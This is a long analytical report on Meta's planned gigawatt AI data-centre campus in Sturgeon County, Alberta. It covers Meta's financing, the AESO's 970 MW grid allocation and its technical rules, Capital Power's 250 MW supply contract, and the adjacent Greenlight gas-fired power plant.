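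Meta is already under contract to spend about US$825 billion, mostly on data centers, AI infrastructure and cloud computing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026). That equals almost six years of capital spending at the 2026 rate, although the cloud contracts are for rented computing and not all of them count as capital spending. The Alberta campus's announced cost is about 1% of the total. Including chips, the campus is roughly estimated to cost C$80 billion (US$57 billion), or about 7% of the total.

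### How Meta pays for large campuses

Until recently, Meta could fund its data centers with the cash from its advertising business. But in the third quarter, its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) fell to minus US$2.1 billion, from US$784 million in the second quarter and US$10.6 billion a year earlier.

Cash is likely to be tight for the full year as well. Operating cash flow for the first nine months was US$97 billion, according to Eastmoney's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元 计划通过股权融资等方式支持AI投资* (2026). At the same rate, the full-year total would be about US$129 billion, which is US$6 billion to US$16 billion less than the planned capital spending. Meta expects higher revenue in the last quarter, which would narrow the gap.

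Eastmoney lists four sources of money for the buildout: operating cash, investment-grade debt, partnerships and share sales. Hyperion is one such partnership, a joint venture owned about 80% by Blue Owl and about 20% by Meta. Meta avoids paying most of the construction cost up front but pays rent for years instead. Meta did not explain in July how the expansion to 5 GW would affect the venture.

Share sales became a much larger part of the plan on 26 October 2026. Meta launched offerings worth about US$35 billion and said it would sell up to US$60 billion more after a new class of non-voting shares begins trading, probably in early 2027. Together, the sales would be the largest equity raise in the company's history (Almazora, 2026, *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*).

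The first US$35 billion consists of US$22.5 billion in ordinary shares and about US$12.5 billion in preferred stock that will convert into ordinary shares. Meta is offering the ordinary shares through forward sale agreements, in which it agrees on the terms now and delivers the shares for cash later. It plans to use the money from the preferred stock for general corporate purposes, so that money is not tied to any particular campus.

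At the end of September, Meta had US$82.45 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly, slightly more than its long-term debt of US$80.92 billion. But the cash and securities would cover only about seven months of capital spending at the 2026 rate, and other large bills may come due. On the day Meta reported its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay US$25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal.

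### What Meta uses the computing for

Meta's advertising business already depends on AI. The company uses models to select the posts and ads each person sees, and small improvements bring in a lot of money because Meta has billions of users. Yamini Sharma and Harshvardhan Kyal, writing for S&P Global in August 2026, credited AI with improving ad targeting and getting people to use Meta's apps more. They also noted widening losses in Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality and devices division.

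The largest clusters also train new general-purpose models. Training can take weeks or months, and the chips must constantly exchange results, so Meta benefits from placing them close together. Louisiana Economic Development describes Hyperion as Meta's largest AI training cluster. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, a term for models intended to compete with the best available.

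Running finished models takes computing power too, and the need grows with the number of users. Meta plans to offer AI glasses, what it calls "personal superintelligence", and AI agents for consumers and businesses. According to Yicai, Meta believes it has enough capacity to shift it between the core business, new products and model training. This makes it hard to predict how Meta will use any one campus. The Sturgeon County campus could open in 2028 with one main use and have another a few years later.

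### Investors' doubts and Meta's reply

Investors mostly accept that AI has helped Meta sell advertisements, but they question whether the additional spending will earn enough to be worthwhile. In August, Sharma and Kyal noted growing concern about spending discipline, and Otto wrote before the October results that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders.

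Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied in the results announcement that "our investments are paying off, the core business is strong". According to Eastmoney, the company said AI has already brought returns by keeping users more engaged and making advertisements more effective. The quarter's results give that claim some support. Meta (2026) reported revenue of US$64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier, and its shares rose by about 5% after the results, according to Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026).

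Costs rose by 68% and operating income fell by 37%, to US$13.0 billion. Much of the increase in costs came from a legal settlement with a group of state attorneys general over the safety of young users. Gerut puts operating income without the settlement at US$22.9 billion, which implies that all other costs rose by about 36%, still faster than revenue.

Meta's reply is convincing for advertising, where the gains already show in its revenue. It is much weaker for the agents, glasses and frontier models the new campuses are partly meant to serve, because it is not yet clear that those products can earn enough to pay for gigawatts of computing. Advertising gains alone could justify some of the new capacity, but neither Meta nor its analysts have separated that part from the rest.

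The main financial risk for Alberta is probably to the later stages of the campus. Meta has bought the land, begun construction and signed long-term power contracts, so the first gigawatt would be costly to abandon. The growth to 1.8 GW still has no date, and Meta can delay chip purchases more easily than it can cancel a half-finished building. Hyperion's expansion shows that Meta may also enlarge a campus long before the original one is complete.

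## The 970 MW grid connection

Meta needed the right to draw a large amount of power from the grid to plan a gigawatt campus in Alberta. The AESO began rationing that right in 2025, announcing in June that it would connect no more than 1,200 MW of new large loads before 2028. The Sturgeon County campus now holds 970 MW of that total.

The AESO was responding to a rush of applications. According to its *Interim Connection Limit and Assignment* (2025), a presentation to developers, 22 load projects had applied for 1.2 GW over five years, and then 44 applied for 17 GW in 16 months. Data centers accounted for 29 of the pending applications and 16,229 MW, well above the province's record demand at the time, 12,384 MW. Proposed power plants had previously exceeded proposed loads by 4 to 6 GW, so the AESO could study each new customer separately and assume there would be enough generation. By mid-2025,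 proposed loads exceeded proposed plants by 6 GW.

An emergency in January 2024 also gave the AESO reason to be careful. With temperatures below −40 °C, more than 9,000 MW of Alberta's generating capacity was unavailable, according to the trade magazine POWER. The AESO used all its contingency reserves and issued a public alert asking people to use less electricity. The resulting drop in demand of about 350 MW, just over a third of the campus's 970 MW, helped avert rotating blackouts.

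### The calculation behind 1,200 MW

The AESO based the limit on the peak of the winter of 2027–28, which it expected on a very cold evening.

| Winter peak, 2027–28 | MW |
|---|---|
| Firm supply | 16,700 |
| Plants out of service or running below capacity | −2,000 |
| Reserves for emergencies and balancing | −750 |
| Forecast peak demand without new large loads | −12,750 |
| Room for large loads | 1,200 |

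Firm supply means gas, hydro, biomass, storage, imports from British Columbia and Montana, and new plants that were nearly certain to open. The AESO counted no solar power, because the peak comes after dark, and no wind power, because Alberta usually has little wind during extreme cold.

The scenario is cautious but not the worst case. It assumes 2,000 MW of plants are unavailable, which is a recent average. If 2,500 MW were out of service, the room for large loads would shrink to 700 MW. (The 9,000 MW in January 2024 is not comparable because it presumably included idle wind and solar farms.) For anything more severe, the AESO would rely on emergency procedures such as another public appeal.

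The demand forecast already looks too low. Alberta's record of 12,785 MW in December 2025 was 35 MW above the forecast for two winters later, even though the forecast included a safety margin. If the record rises by another 401 MW by that winter, matching the last increase, the same calculation leaves 764 MW, which is less than the campus's allocation. New plants could make up the difference, and the campus will probably not open until after that winter, and then in stages. The limit is still defensible, but the margin is smaller than it seemed in June 2025.

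According to the energy analyst Nieboer, Alberta retired about 6 GW of coal-fired capacity between 2019 and 2023 and added even more gas and renewable capacity, while demand had been flat for over a decade. The power lines that once served the coal plants were still in place. Largely for these reasons, the AESO could offer 1,200 MW without first reinforcing the transmission network.

### How two developers ended up with all of it

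Only projects of at least 75 MW that had reached the study stage of the AESO's process could compete. Each developer needed a letter of support from its municipality, power flow studies showing that the network could carry the load without reinforcement, and a security deposit of about C$14 million per 100 MW. At that rate, the deposit for 970 MW would be about C$136 million.

The AESO divided the capacity in proportion to what each developer had qualified for:

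Developer's share = 1,200 MW × developer's qualified MW ÷ all qualified MW.

Five developers qualified, with 15 projects totaling 4,800 MW, according to the AESO's September update (2025). The formula therefore gave each developer a quarter of what it had qualified for. The Greenlight partners, Pembina and Kineticor, had applied for 1,800 MW, according to the BOE Report, so their initial offer would have been at most 450 MW.

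Developers could increase their share of the capacity in two ways. If one turned down its offer, the AESO would divide the freed capacity among the rest by the same formula. The AESO also let developers trade their initial offers with one another, as they had requested. By September only two developers remained: Pembina and Kineticor, jointly, and TransAlta, a Calgary power company that wants to put data centers beside its Keephills power station west of Edmonton.

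Nieboer puts TransAlta's original request at about 395 MW. The AESO's formula, applied to just these two requests, gives Greenlight 984 MW and TransAlta 216 MW. The final figures were 970 MW and 230 MW, so the lopsided split is close to what the formula would have produced once the other three developers had dropped out. Nieboer says only these two projects met the readiness requirements, but the AESO counted five qualified developers. Pembina credits its allocation partly to "subsequent commercial efforts", which suggests that it made deals with some of the other developers, though it has not said what any such deals cost.

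### From Greenlight's 907 MW to Meta's 970 MW

In October 2025, Pembina put the Greenlight allocation at 907 MW. That month, TransAlta signed a contract with the AESO for its full allocation of 230 MW, according to TransAlta's *Q3 2025 Results Conference Call Transcript* (2025). The two allocations totaled 1,137 MW, leaving 63 MW of the limit unallocated.

That 63 MW is the difference between 907 and 970. In September the AESO had assigned all 1,200 MW to three projects belonging to two developers. By the end of the process, the AESO's *Large Load Projects* listed only GLDC Load, with 970 MW, and the first phase of the Keephills data center, with 230 MW. Most likely, the third project held the other 63 MW and its developer merged it into the Greenlight allocation. The AESO's November 2025 statement, *Data Centre Staged Energizations*, supports this by mentioning the "subsequent aggregation"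 of the allocated megawatts.

The Greenlight partners assigned the allocation to their customer, which then signed its own contract with the AESO. The partners did not name the customer, but the Government of Alberta now lists the 970 MW as Meta's allocation. Because the customer holds the contract, Meta can connect to the grid even if the gas plant is late.

Meta's share is

970 MW ÷ 1,200 MW = 81% of the limit, and

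970 MW ÷ 12,785 MW = 7.6% of Alberta's record peak.

TransAlta holds the other 19%. For comparison, the whole city of Edmonton draws about 1,400 MW.

### The case against giving one project most of the capacity

The 970 MW is no longer available to smaller projects that might have opened sooner, and a delay at one campus could leave most of the limit unused. Other developers have to wait for the AESO's second phase, which will favor projects that bring their own generation. One of these developers, Capital Power, will supply Meta but also wants a data center beside its Genesee power station that would use up to 1,500 MW, more than the entire limit. The company told local residents in its *Genesee Generating Station Newsletter Winter 2025* (2025) that the limit had "determined which projects could proceed".

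The division formula also has a weakness, because developers can get a larger share by requesting more capacity. The deposit only partly discourages this, since the AESO based it on the capacity a developer was likely to receive, not the larger amount requested.

Some public criticism has been about grid power for data centers in general. In *Temporary Grid Power for Data Centres Will Raise Electricity Bills*, Macpherson objects to a later AESO plan to offer them more grid power. That objection would apply however the AESO divided the capacity.

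In its defense, the AESO says it has to give every developer a reasonable opportunity to connect while keeping the grid reliable. It gave priority to advanced projects so that construction could start soon, used a published formula, and argued that trading would direct the capacity to its best use. This is fairly persuasive, because an equal split among the five qualified developers would have given each 240 MW, too little for a gigawatt campus. But trading favored developers with a rich customer, and the AESO accepted the risk of relying on one very large project.

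Meta has a financial reason to use the capacity, because a customer that cancels, delays or reduces its contract must give five years' notice or pay a charge.

### What the allocation does and does not give Meta

The contract is for what the AESO calls demand transmission service, a firm right to draw up to 970 MW through the transmission network in return for transmission fees. It doesn't include electricity or set a price for it, so Meta has to buy power separately.

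Krugel (2026) reported in *Meta data centre in Alberta to start up ahead of adjacent* that Meta may sign agreements with suppliers other than Capital Power if it needs them before the gas plant opens. Capital Power does not cover 720 MW of the connection. If Meta used the whole connection and paid the pool price for that 720 MW at a 90% load factor, each C$10 rise in the price per MWh would cost it about C$57 million a year.

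Any further firm capacity for the campus has to come from the AESO's second phase. Eligible customers can also draw more than their contracted amount when the network has spare capacity, but the AESO can interrupt that service at any time.

The allocation also does not guarantee an opening date. The AESO often writes contracts in stages, with a date for each block of load. It describes the later dates as the latest allowed, not targets, and will bring them forward if a project is ready early.

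### AltaLink's lines and the approvals they need

The campus still needs its own lines to the existing high-voltage network and a substation to lower the voltage. AltaLink, the transmission company that Meta has named as a partner, has the job of connecting the site. The AESO's connection process has five stages:

1. In the first two stages, the developer's consultants study how the load would affect the network. The AESO picks a connection option, and the customer signs its contract.
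2. In the third, the AESO sets the technical requirements for the site in a document called a functional specification, and prepares to show the regulator that the connection is necessary.
3. In the fourth, the AUC decides whether the lines are needed and where they may go, and issues a permit and license.
4. In the fifth, the transmission company builds the lines and substation and switches on the supply.

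The signed contract allowed the project to move to the third stage once it had completed the remaining studies. The AUC has no separate category for data centers, so it applies the same public-interest test to AltaLink's works as to any other power line. Grid power could be available as early as 2027, and the lines must be ready by the second half of 2028 for Capital Power's contract to start on time.

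A site this large needs several circuits, because the AESO does not want one broken line to disconnect all of it. *Guide to AESO Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres* (Safari, Hajian and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that assume, for illustration only, that Alberta's grid can safely lose 200 MW of load at once. A 500 MW site would have two circuits, each able to carry the full load. If one failed, the site would have 30 minutes to cut its draw by 300 MW, to the 200 MW that the grid could safely lose if the second circuit also failed. By the same method, a 1,000 MW site would need three large circuits or four smaller ones. The AESO will settle the design for each site individually.

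### What happens if the campus suddenly disconnects

Generators across Alberta normally turn in step, producing alternating current at 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. If a large load suddenly stops drawing power, the plants produce more than customers are using, and the surplus flows out on the lines to British Columbia and Montana. If the surplus overloads those lines and they disconnect, Alberta's grid is isolated and its generators speed up, raising the frequency. Plants shut down to protect themselves when the frequency gets too high, and if too many do so at once, they can cause a blackout.

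Alberta is more exposed to this than most of North America because its grid is small and has few connections to its neighbors. The province has automatic systems that disconnect customers when the frequency falls too low, but no equivalent protection against high frequency.

On 31 May 2025, the lines to British Columbia and Montana disconnected while Alberta was exporting 980 MW, nearly equal to Meta's allocation. The frequency rose to 60.49 Hz and generators adjusted their output, according to the Market Surveillance Administrator's *Wholesale Market Report Q2 2025*. The grid kept operating, but if a 970 MW campus dropped out during similar exports and the surge also disconnected the lines, Alberta would lose about 1,950 MW of demand almost at once.

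Data centers are prone to disconnecting from the grid because their equipment is sensitive to voltage. A fault on a distant line can make the voltage dip for a fraction of a second, and a data center may switch to batteries or backup generators. That protects the chips, but the grid loses the load. Safari and colleagues note that this has already happened elsewhere during faults that the network cleared normally.

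Once Greenlight is running, the campus would also immediately draw replacement power from the grid if part of the plant failed. In mid-2025 the AESO's limit for the largest single loss of supply was 466 MW, half of Greenlight's 932 MW. If the plant has two equal units, losing either one would reach but not exceed that limit.

### The AESO's rules for large data centers

The AESO published its guide to the technical requirements in June 2026. The main requirement is that no single electrical fault may cause a data center to drop more load than the grid can safely lose. The others address specific ways a large data center can disturb the grid.

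A data center must keep drawing power from the grid through brief faults. It must tolerate a voltage drop below 45% of normal for 0.15 seconds, or to between 75% and 90% for three seconds, without switching to its batteries or generators. By default, it must return to its previous draw within a second after the voltage recovers. It must also run indefinitely at any frequency between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, a range that includes the peak frequency reached in May 2025.

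The AESO may limit how fast a data center changes its draw to 10 MW a minute in normal operation. At that rate, the campus would take 97 minutes to go from zero to 970 MW. After a disconnection, the operator needs the AESO's permission before closing any breaker that could change the load by more than 50 MW.

**Smoothing rapid swings.** Chips training an AI model work in step, then pause together to exchange results or save their progress. Their power use can drop from maximum to nearly idle and back within seconds, too fast for power plants to follow. The AESO keeps a margin of 65 MW, less than 7% of Meta's allocation, on the lines to other regions to absorb short-term variations. If Meta uses the campus mainly for training, it will probably need batteries or other storage, or software that evens out the chips' power use.

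If Alberta has too little generation, automatic systems cut off some customers to stop the frequency from falling further. Data centers must have relays that allow this, and the AESO may require a site to be able to disconnect its entire load. Meta's right to 970 MW is therefore firm in ordinary conditions but does not guarantee power in a severe emergency.

The AESO may consider exemptions from the voltage and frequency rules for data centers that struggle to meet them, if detailed studies show no harm to the grid. Meta signed its contract before the rules were final, though the AESO had released a draft in August 2025. To avoid delaying projects, the AESO planned to issue functional specifications with gaps for requirements it was still writing. Meta may therefore have to add equipment to the campus after construction has begun.

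## The 250 MW supply agreement with Capital Power

Meta's main contract so far for grid electricity is with Capital Power, which will sell it 250 MW for more than ten years.

### From an unnamed developer to Meta

Capital Power (2025) announced at an investor day in Toronto on 10 December 2025 that it had signed a binding memorandum of understanding with an "investment-grade data centre developer", meaning one that rating agencies consider a safe borrower. The memorandum committed the two companies to negotiate a contract for 250 MW from Capital Power's Alberta plants for at least ten years, starting in 2028. If they failed to agree, Capital Power would receive a termination fee, but the company did not disclose the amount.

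The company's chief executive, Avik Dey, said several companies would produce electricity for the project, according to Stockwatch's *Globe says Capital Power in Alberta data centre deal* (2025). Dey's statement was public evidence, seven months before anyone confirmed the customer's name, that the 250 MW was only part of a larger supply. The memorandum came less than two weeks after the federal government agreed to suspend its clean electricity regulations in Alberta.

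The agreement of 8 July 2026 kept the outline almost unchanged, but named Meta and narrowed the start from 2028 to the second half of 2028. Dey said on a call with analysts that the work had taken three years and that Capital Power had played an important part in bringing Meta to Alberta, but he gave no details of that part. In BNN Bloomberg's *Meta deal positions Alberta as AI infrastructure hub*, he said the company was getting no incentives from the provincial government.

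### The missing price

Capital Power disclosed that Meta will make capacity payments for keeping power available and energy payments for each megawatt-hour. Capital Power's whole Alberta fleet backs the contract, so no single plant has to supply it.

Neither company has disclosed the price, whether it rises with inflation, or exactly how long the contract lasts. It is also unclear how much Meta must pay if it uses less than 250 MW or what Capital Power owes if it cannot deliver.

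On Capital Power's (2026) second-quarter call, Maurice Choi, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, asked how the contract price compared with forward prices, which are what traders pay today for electricity in future years. Dey would not compare them, but said the contract reflected "appropriate risk sharing" and the company's own view of the cost of new entry, the average price a new power plant would have to earn to repay its builders. He added that few people trade Alberta power many years ahead, so forward prices do not fully reflect the company's outlook. This suggests that Meta is paying more than the forward price, though Dey did not say so.

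The cost of the Greenlight plant gives a rough estimate of the cost of new entry. At C$4.6 billion for 932 MW, the plant costs about C$4.9 million per MW. If investors need a tenth of that back each year and the plant runs at 90% of its maximum, capital costs come to about C$63 per MWh. Fuel adds about C$18, assuming 7 gigajoules of gas per MWh at C$2.50 per gigajoule. The total is about C$80 per MWh before maintenance and carbon costs.

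Capital Power's existing plants can probably make money at a lower price. But a customer that wants firm power and cannot find it elsewhere has to pay for a new plant, and Dey said the company uses replacement cost as a benchmark in its negotiations. C$80 is therefore a reasonable high-end example, though it is not an estimate of what Meta pays.

### How a fixed price works in a common market

Although Capital Power's plants feed the common grid, a contract can still fix the price for both sides by settling the difference from the pool price. With an illustrative contract price of C$70 per MWh, it would work like this:

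1. Capital Power sells its output to the pool and receives the pool price. Meta buys from the pool and pays the same price.
2. If the pool price is C$40, Meta pays Capital Power another C$30 per MWh.
3. If the pool price is C$120, Capital Power pays Meta C$50 per MWh.

Either way, Capital Power ends up with C$70 and Meta pays C$70, for 250 MW. The companies have not said whether they will settle their agreement this way or register it as a direct sale, but a fixed price would protect them from swings in the pool price under either arrangement.

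The capacity payment matters most if Meta fills the campus slowly. Suppose Meta pays C$43.8 million a year for capacity plus C$40 for each MWh it uses. If it uses the full 250 MW all year, the average cost is C$60 per MWh. If it uses only half, the capacity payment stays the same and the average rises to C$80. The payment gives Capital Power some income even if Meta has not yet installed its chips.

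### A year's revenue

Supplying 250 MW for every hour of a year comes to

250 MW × 8,760 h = 2,190,000 MWh, or 2.19 TWh.

Capital Power generated 21.6 TWh at its plants in Canada and the United States in the first half of 2026, according to its second-quarter results (Capital Power, 2026). At that pace, the Meta contract would account for about 5% of the company's output.

Annual revenue would be C$131.4 million at an average contract price of C$60 per MWh, counting both kinds of payment, and C$175.2 million at C$80. The table compares these sums with what the same electricity would earn at three average pool prices. All the prices are illustrative.

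| Average pool price | Revenue from the pool | Gain or loss with a C$60 contract | Gain or loss with a C$80 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| C$40 per MWh | C$87.6 million | +C$43.8 million | +C$87.6 million |
| C$70 per MWh | C$153.3 million | −C$21.9 million | +C$21.9 million |
| C$100 per MWh | C$219.0 million | −C$87.6 million | −C$43.8 million |

Every C$10 change in the average pool price moves the pool revenue by C$21.9 million a year, while the contract revenue stays the same.

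The comparison slightly understates what Capital Power could earn without the contract because it assumes that the company sells the same amount every hour. Gas plants usually earn more than the average price because they can cut output when prices are low and raise it when prices are high. Capital Power keeps some of that flexibility under the contract. If running a plant costs C$30 per MWh and the pool price falls to C$15 on a windy night, the company can turn the plant down and meet its obligation with cheaper power from the pool.

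### Who bears which risk

With a fixed price, Meta avoids price spikes on 250 MW but overpays if the pool price stays low. Capital Power gives up the extra revenue from price spikes but is protected from low prices.

It is not clear who bears the cost of fuel. Under a tolling agreement, the customer pays for a plant's availability and its fuel. Capital Power has a tolling agreement for its Arlington Valley plant in Arizona, but describes the Meta contract as an energy supply agreement. If the energy price is fixed, Capital Power bears the risk of higher gas prices. At 7 gigajoules of gas per MWh, each increase of C$1 per gigajoule would cost it about C$15 million a year. If the energy price follows the gas price, Meta bears that cost.

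The same uncertainty applies to carbon charges, which could change considerably over ten years. In its July announcement, Capital Power listed changes in electricity, gas and carbon prices among the risks to its expected results. This is weak evidence that it has kept some of the exposure, because companies tend to list risks broadly.

Capital Power probably bears most of the outage risk, because it has promised a block of power from its fleet rather than from a single plant. Its plants in both countries were available 87% of the time in the second quarter of 2026, when it does much of its maintenance. A single plant with that record could not supply Meta around the clock, but Capital Power can cover an outage at one plant with power from another. Besides Genesee, its largest Alberta station, it owns half of the 881 MW Shepard plant in Calgary, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Capital Power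 agrees to $14-billion takeover by Apollo and CPP Investments* (2026). The Meta contract equals about 11% of the company's share of the two plants' capacity.

A province-wide shortage would be expensive for Capital Power. If it had to buy all 250 MW from the pool for a day at C$800 per MWh and resell it at C$70, it would lose about C$4.4 million. This is more likely than it sounds, because the failure of a large plant can itself cause the price spike.

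If the campus opens late, Capital Power can sell the electricity to the pool instead. It would lose the difference between the contract price and the pool price (up to C$87.6 million a year in the table's examples), minus anything Meta owed for the delay. Capital Power lists Meta's completion of the data center as a risk, so at least some of the income apparently depends on it. A developer that had built a plant for the contract would be much worse off, with loans to repay and no customer.

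Meta failing to pay is the least likely problem. In July, S&P rated Meta AA− and Moody's rated it Aa3, the fourth-highest grade at each agency.

### Steadier income without a new plant

Capital Power has good reason to want less exposure to Alberta's pool price, which had fallen by 70% since 2023, according to *Capital Power’s Q2 2025 performance steady amid market shifts* (2025). If the price fell from C$100 to C$30 per MWh, for example, a plant selling 250 MW around the clock would see its annual revenue drop from C$219 million to about C$66 million. Lower pool prices and lower output in Alberta hurt the company's results again in the second quarter of 2026.

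The company normally protects itself by selling some of its power in advance. In July its chief financial officer, Kevin MacIntosh, said it had already fixed the price for a significant majority of its 2027 output in Alberta. He expected prices to stay weak in 2027 but said 2028 prices were rising in response to the AESO's second phase of data center connections. Few traders buy power for the 2030s, so a contract with one large customer is probably the only practical way to fix a price for that long.

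Capital Power also points out that the agreement puts no new capital at risk. The plants already exist, and the company would run them anyway. Predictable income helps it keep its investment-grade credit rating, which makes borrowing cheaper. The agreement's main cost is the profit the company gives up in years when the pool price is high.

Capital Power has not said how much the contract is worth. In July it raised its estimate of the extra annual profit its existing plants could earn from about C$1 billion to C$1.25 billion, measured as adjusted EBITDA (roughly profit before interest, tax and depreciation). MacIntosh said the Meta deal was one reason for the increase, because it makes part of the company's merchant income less uncertain. He said the biggest reason was progress in talks with customers about renewing other contracts.

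The C$1.25 billion is the optimistic end of the estimate, and the low end is C$775 million. MacIntosh divided the estimate into C$400–550 million from contracts and plant upgrades, mainly in the United States, and C$375–700 million from higher market prices, partly in Alberta.

The contract will not affect Capital Power's revenue until 2028. The company's profit in the third quarter of 2026 was C$67 million, down from C$154 million a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian electrical utility reports $67M in Q3 net income* (2026).

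### Genesee and the next customer

Capital Power's larger ambition is a data center beside its Genesee station, southwest of Edmonton. The gas-fired station has a capacity of 1,857 MW and about 10,000 acres of developable land. The Meta contract does not commit Genesee's output, so the company can still offer it to another customer.

Capital Power cannot currently use some of its capacity at Genesee because the AESO's 466 MW limit on the largest single loss of supply also restricts how much one generating unit can produce. Two of Genesee's units exceeded 600 MW in tests in July. If both could run at 600 MW, the station would provide another 268 MW, slightly more than Capital Power has promised Meta. Dey said the capacity above 466 MW would count toward the new generation that the AESO favors in its second phase. The company was still working with the AESO on how to release it.

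Dey's plans go well beyond that. The company's earlier grid applications for Genesee came to 1.5 GW. On 3 December 2026, Dey said up to 2 GW was possible within four years and that he was talking to several hyperscale companies, according to Potkins (2026), in *Capital Power deal means a lot more energy for Alberta data-centre development*. That would be twice the size of Meta's announced campus and more than the whole station can generate, so it would almost certainly require new plants. A year earlier, Dey had said the federal agreement made it feasible to consider expanding Genesee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Is Open for AI Data Centers After Carney Shift on Energy* (2025).

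New plants need gas turbines, which are scarce. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie counted 110 GW of global orders at the end of 2025, against manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW. In November 2026, Dey saw early signs that the shortage was easing, as pauses on data centers in parts of the United States freed turbines that other developers had reserved. Prices were still high, and he cautioned that it was too early to call the change lasting. The talks about Genesee had not produced a named customer by early December, so the 2 GW is still a target.

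Dey gave the new figure on the day Capital Power agreed to a takeover worth about C$14 billion, or C$21 billion including debt. The New York investment firm Apollo and CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension fund, lead the buying group. The group is offering C$85 a share, 23% above the previous day's price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Capital Power to be taken private by CPPIB, Apollo* (2026). Shareholders are due to vote in February 2027, and the companies expect to close the deal in the second half of that year, about a year before Meta's contract begins.

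Capital Power would keep its management and its Edmonton headquarters. The new owners say they can provide long-term capital, which would help fund Genesee's expensive expansion. But private companies usually publish less, so outsiders may find it even harder to learn what the Meta contract is worth.

### New demand, existing plants

The contract fixes a price between Capital Power and Meta but adds no generating capacity in Alberta. Capital Power's plants already sell into the provincial power pool, which helps supply homes and businesses. Those customers will still need electricity when the campus opens, and Meta will add up to 250 MW of demand under this contract alone.

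In September 2025, AESO warned that data center developers kept asking for grid power without offering matching generation, and that the province would need new supply to meet their requests.

Dey responds that Alberta's market has attracted new plants for more than 20 years. When demand grows, private companies build more generation without government funding. He also argues that Alberta already has reliable gas plants that can serve large new customers. Capital Power says the Meta deal uses its existing capacity.

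The claim that Alberta has enough supply for the 250 MW is convincing in most hours. Low pool prices suggest that the province has had plenty of generation, and the AESO's limit on new large loads already allows for the whole 970 MW connection on a cold winter evening. The argument is weaker on price, because investors in Alberta's market build plants when they expect prices to be high enough to recover their costs. Demand may therefore push prices up well before new plants can bring them down. Capital Power's forecast of extra profit relies partly on higher Alberta prices, so households could pay more even if the grid never runs short.

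The contract may slightly limit the increase in pool prices. A generator that has sold 250 MW at a fixed price gains less from a high pool price, so it has less reason to withhold power to raise it. But that effect is small next to the effect of the campus's demand, which Meta would have needed to meet with or without Capital Power. The timing of new generation matters more, since existing plants will have to supply the campus until Greenlight opens.

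## The Greenlight gas power plant

The Greenlight Electricity Centre should be in service in the second half of 2030. Its owners have permits for 1,864 MW but have committed money only to the first half, 932 MW. The plant's 98-hectare site is next to Meta's campus and about 8.5 kilometers east of the town of Gibbons, according to the Alberta Utilities Commission.

### How a combined-cycle plant works

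The first half of the plant has two identical units of 466 MW each. Stantec's *Greenlight Electricity Centre Project Application to the Alberta Utilities Commission* (2025) describes them as single-shaft units, meaning that a gas turbine and a steam turbine turn the same generator. Siemens Energy is supplying all the turbines and generators. Each unit makes electricity from the same fuel twice:

1. The gas turbine compresses air, mixes it with natural gas and burns the mixture. The hot gas expands through the turbine's blades and spins the shaft.
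2. The exhaust, still at roughly 600 °C, flows through a boiler called a heat recovery steam generator and turns water into high-pressure steam.
3. The steam drives the steam turbine, which adds its power to the shaft. The exhaust has cooled to about 73 °C by the time it leaves through a 60-meter stack.
4. Fans blow outside air over tubes containing the used steam. The steam condenses, and the water returns to the boiler.
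5. A transformer raises the generator's output from 22,000 to 240,000 volts, ready for the power lines.

A combined-cycle plant produces up to 50% more electricity from the same fuel than a gas turbine alone, according to Stantec's *Greenlight Electricity Centre Project Initial Project Description* (2025). At the full 50%, the gas turbine would account for about 310 MW of each unit's output and the steam turbine for about 155 MW.

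The air-cooled condensers in step 4 avoid the heavy water use of cooling towers. News reports in July had left open whether the plant would use that much water. It will take some water from Sturgeon County's municipal supply to top up its steam system. Like the campus's dry coolers, the condensers work less well in hot weather. Heat also reduces the output of gas turbines, so the plant will produce the least power on the afternoons when Meta's cooling fans need the most.

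### Efficiency and gas use

Pembina Pipeline estimates that the plant will need about 150 million cubic feet of gas a day. A thousand cubic feet of pipeline gas contains about 1.055 gigajoules (GJ) of energy, and a megawatt-hour equals 3.6 GJ. If the plant runs at full output all day:

Fuel: 150,000 × 1.055 GJ = 158,250 GJ

Electricity: 932 MW × 24 h × 3.6 GJ per MWh = 80,525 GJ

Efficiency: 80,525 ÷ 158,250 = 51%.

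The Greenlight plant needs about 7.1 GJ of gas to generate each MWh. A plant without the steam turbines could need up to 225 million cubic feet of gas a day for the same output.

Stantec gives a higher efficiency, 55% to 65%, but its maximum fuel figure for the full 1,864 MW, 297,272 GJ a day, works out at 54%. The difference probably comes from how engineers count the fuel's energy. Burning gas produces water vapor, which carries some heat up the stack, and turbine makers usually leave that heat out of the calculation. Leaving it out makes the same plant look about a tenth more efficient, so 51% becomes 56% and 54% becomes 60%. The top of Stantec's range still looks too optimistic, because at 65% the plant would need only about 130 million cubic feet of gas a day.

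The plant will get gas from two pipeline systems, TC Energy's Nova network and a planned extension of the Alliance Pipeline to Fort Saskatchewan, so it should be able to keep running if one has a problem. The extension is due in late 2029, but its backers had not yet made their own investment decision as of July 2026.

David Pickup, who directs the Pembina Institute's electricity program, argues that the plant will "massively increase demand for gas" and help push up Albertans' electricity prices (Pembina Institute's *Greenlight Electricity Centre, and "tripling" of Canadian LNG exports* (2026)). He is right about the direction of the price effect, since gas plants often set the pool price and their offers depend on the price of gas. The size of the effect is more doubtful, because Greenlight would use at most about 1.5% of the more than 10 billion cubic feet of gas Alberta produces each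 day. Pickup's argument is stronger for the combined effect of several such plants and the planned growth in gas exports.

### Who owns the plant

Pembina Pipeline and Morgan Stanley Infrastructure Partners, an investment fund manager, each own 47.5% of Greenlight. Kineticor, the Calgary company that led the plant's development, owns the other 5%.

Until the summer of 2026, Pembina and Kineticor were equal partners. Morgan Stanley's fund then bought the 50% interest of OPTrust, the pension fund that owns most of Kineticor. Kineticor received its 5% stake when the partners made their final investment decision on 2 July, a week after the AUC approved the plant. Pembina and Morgan Stanley will split the remaining capital spending equally, so Kineticor's stake appears to be a reward for its development work.

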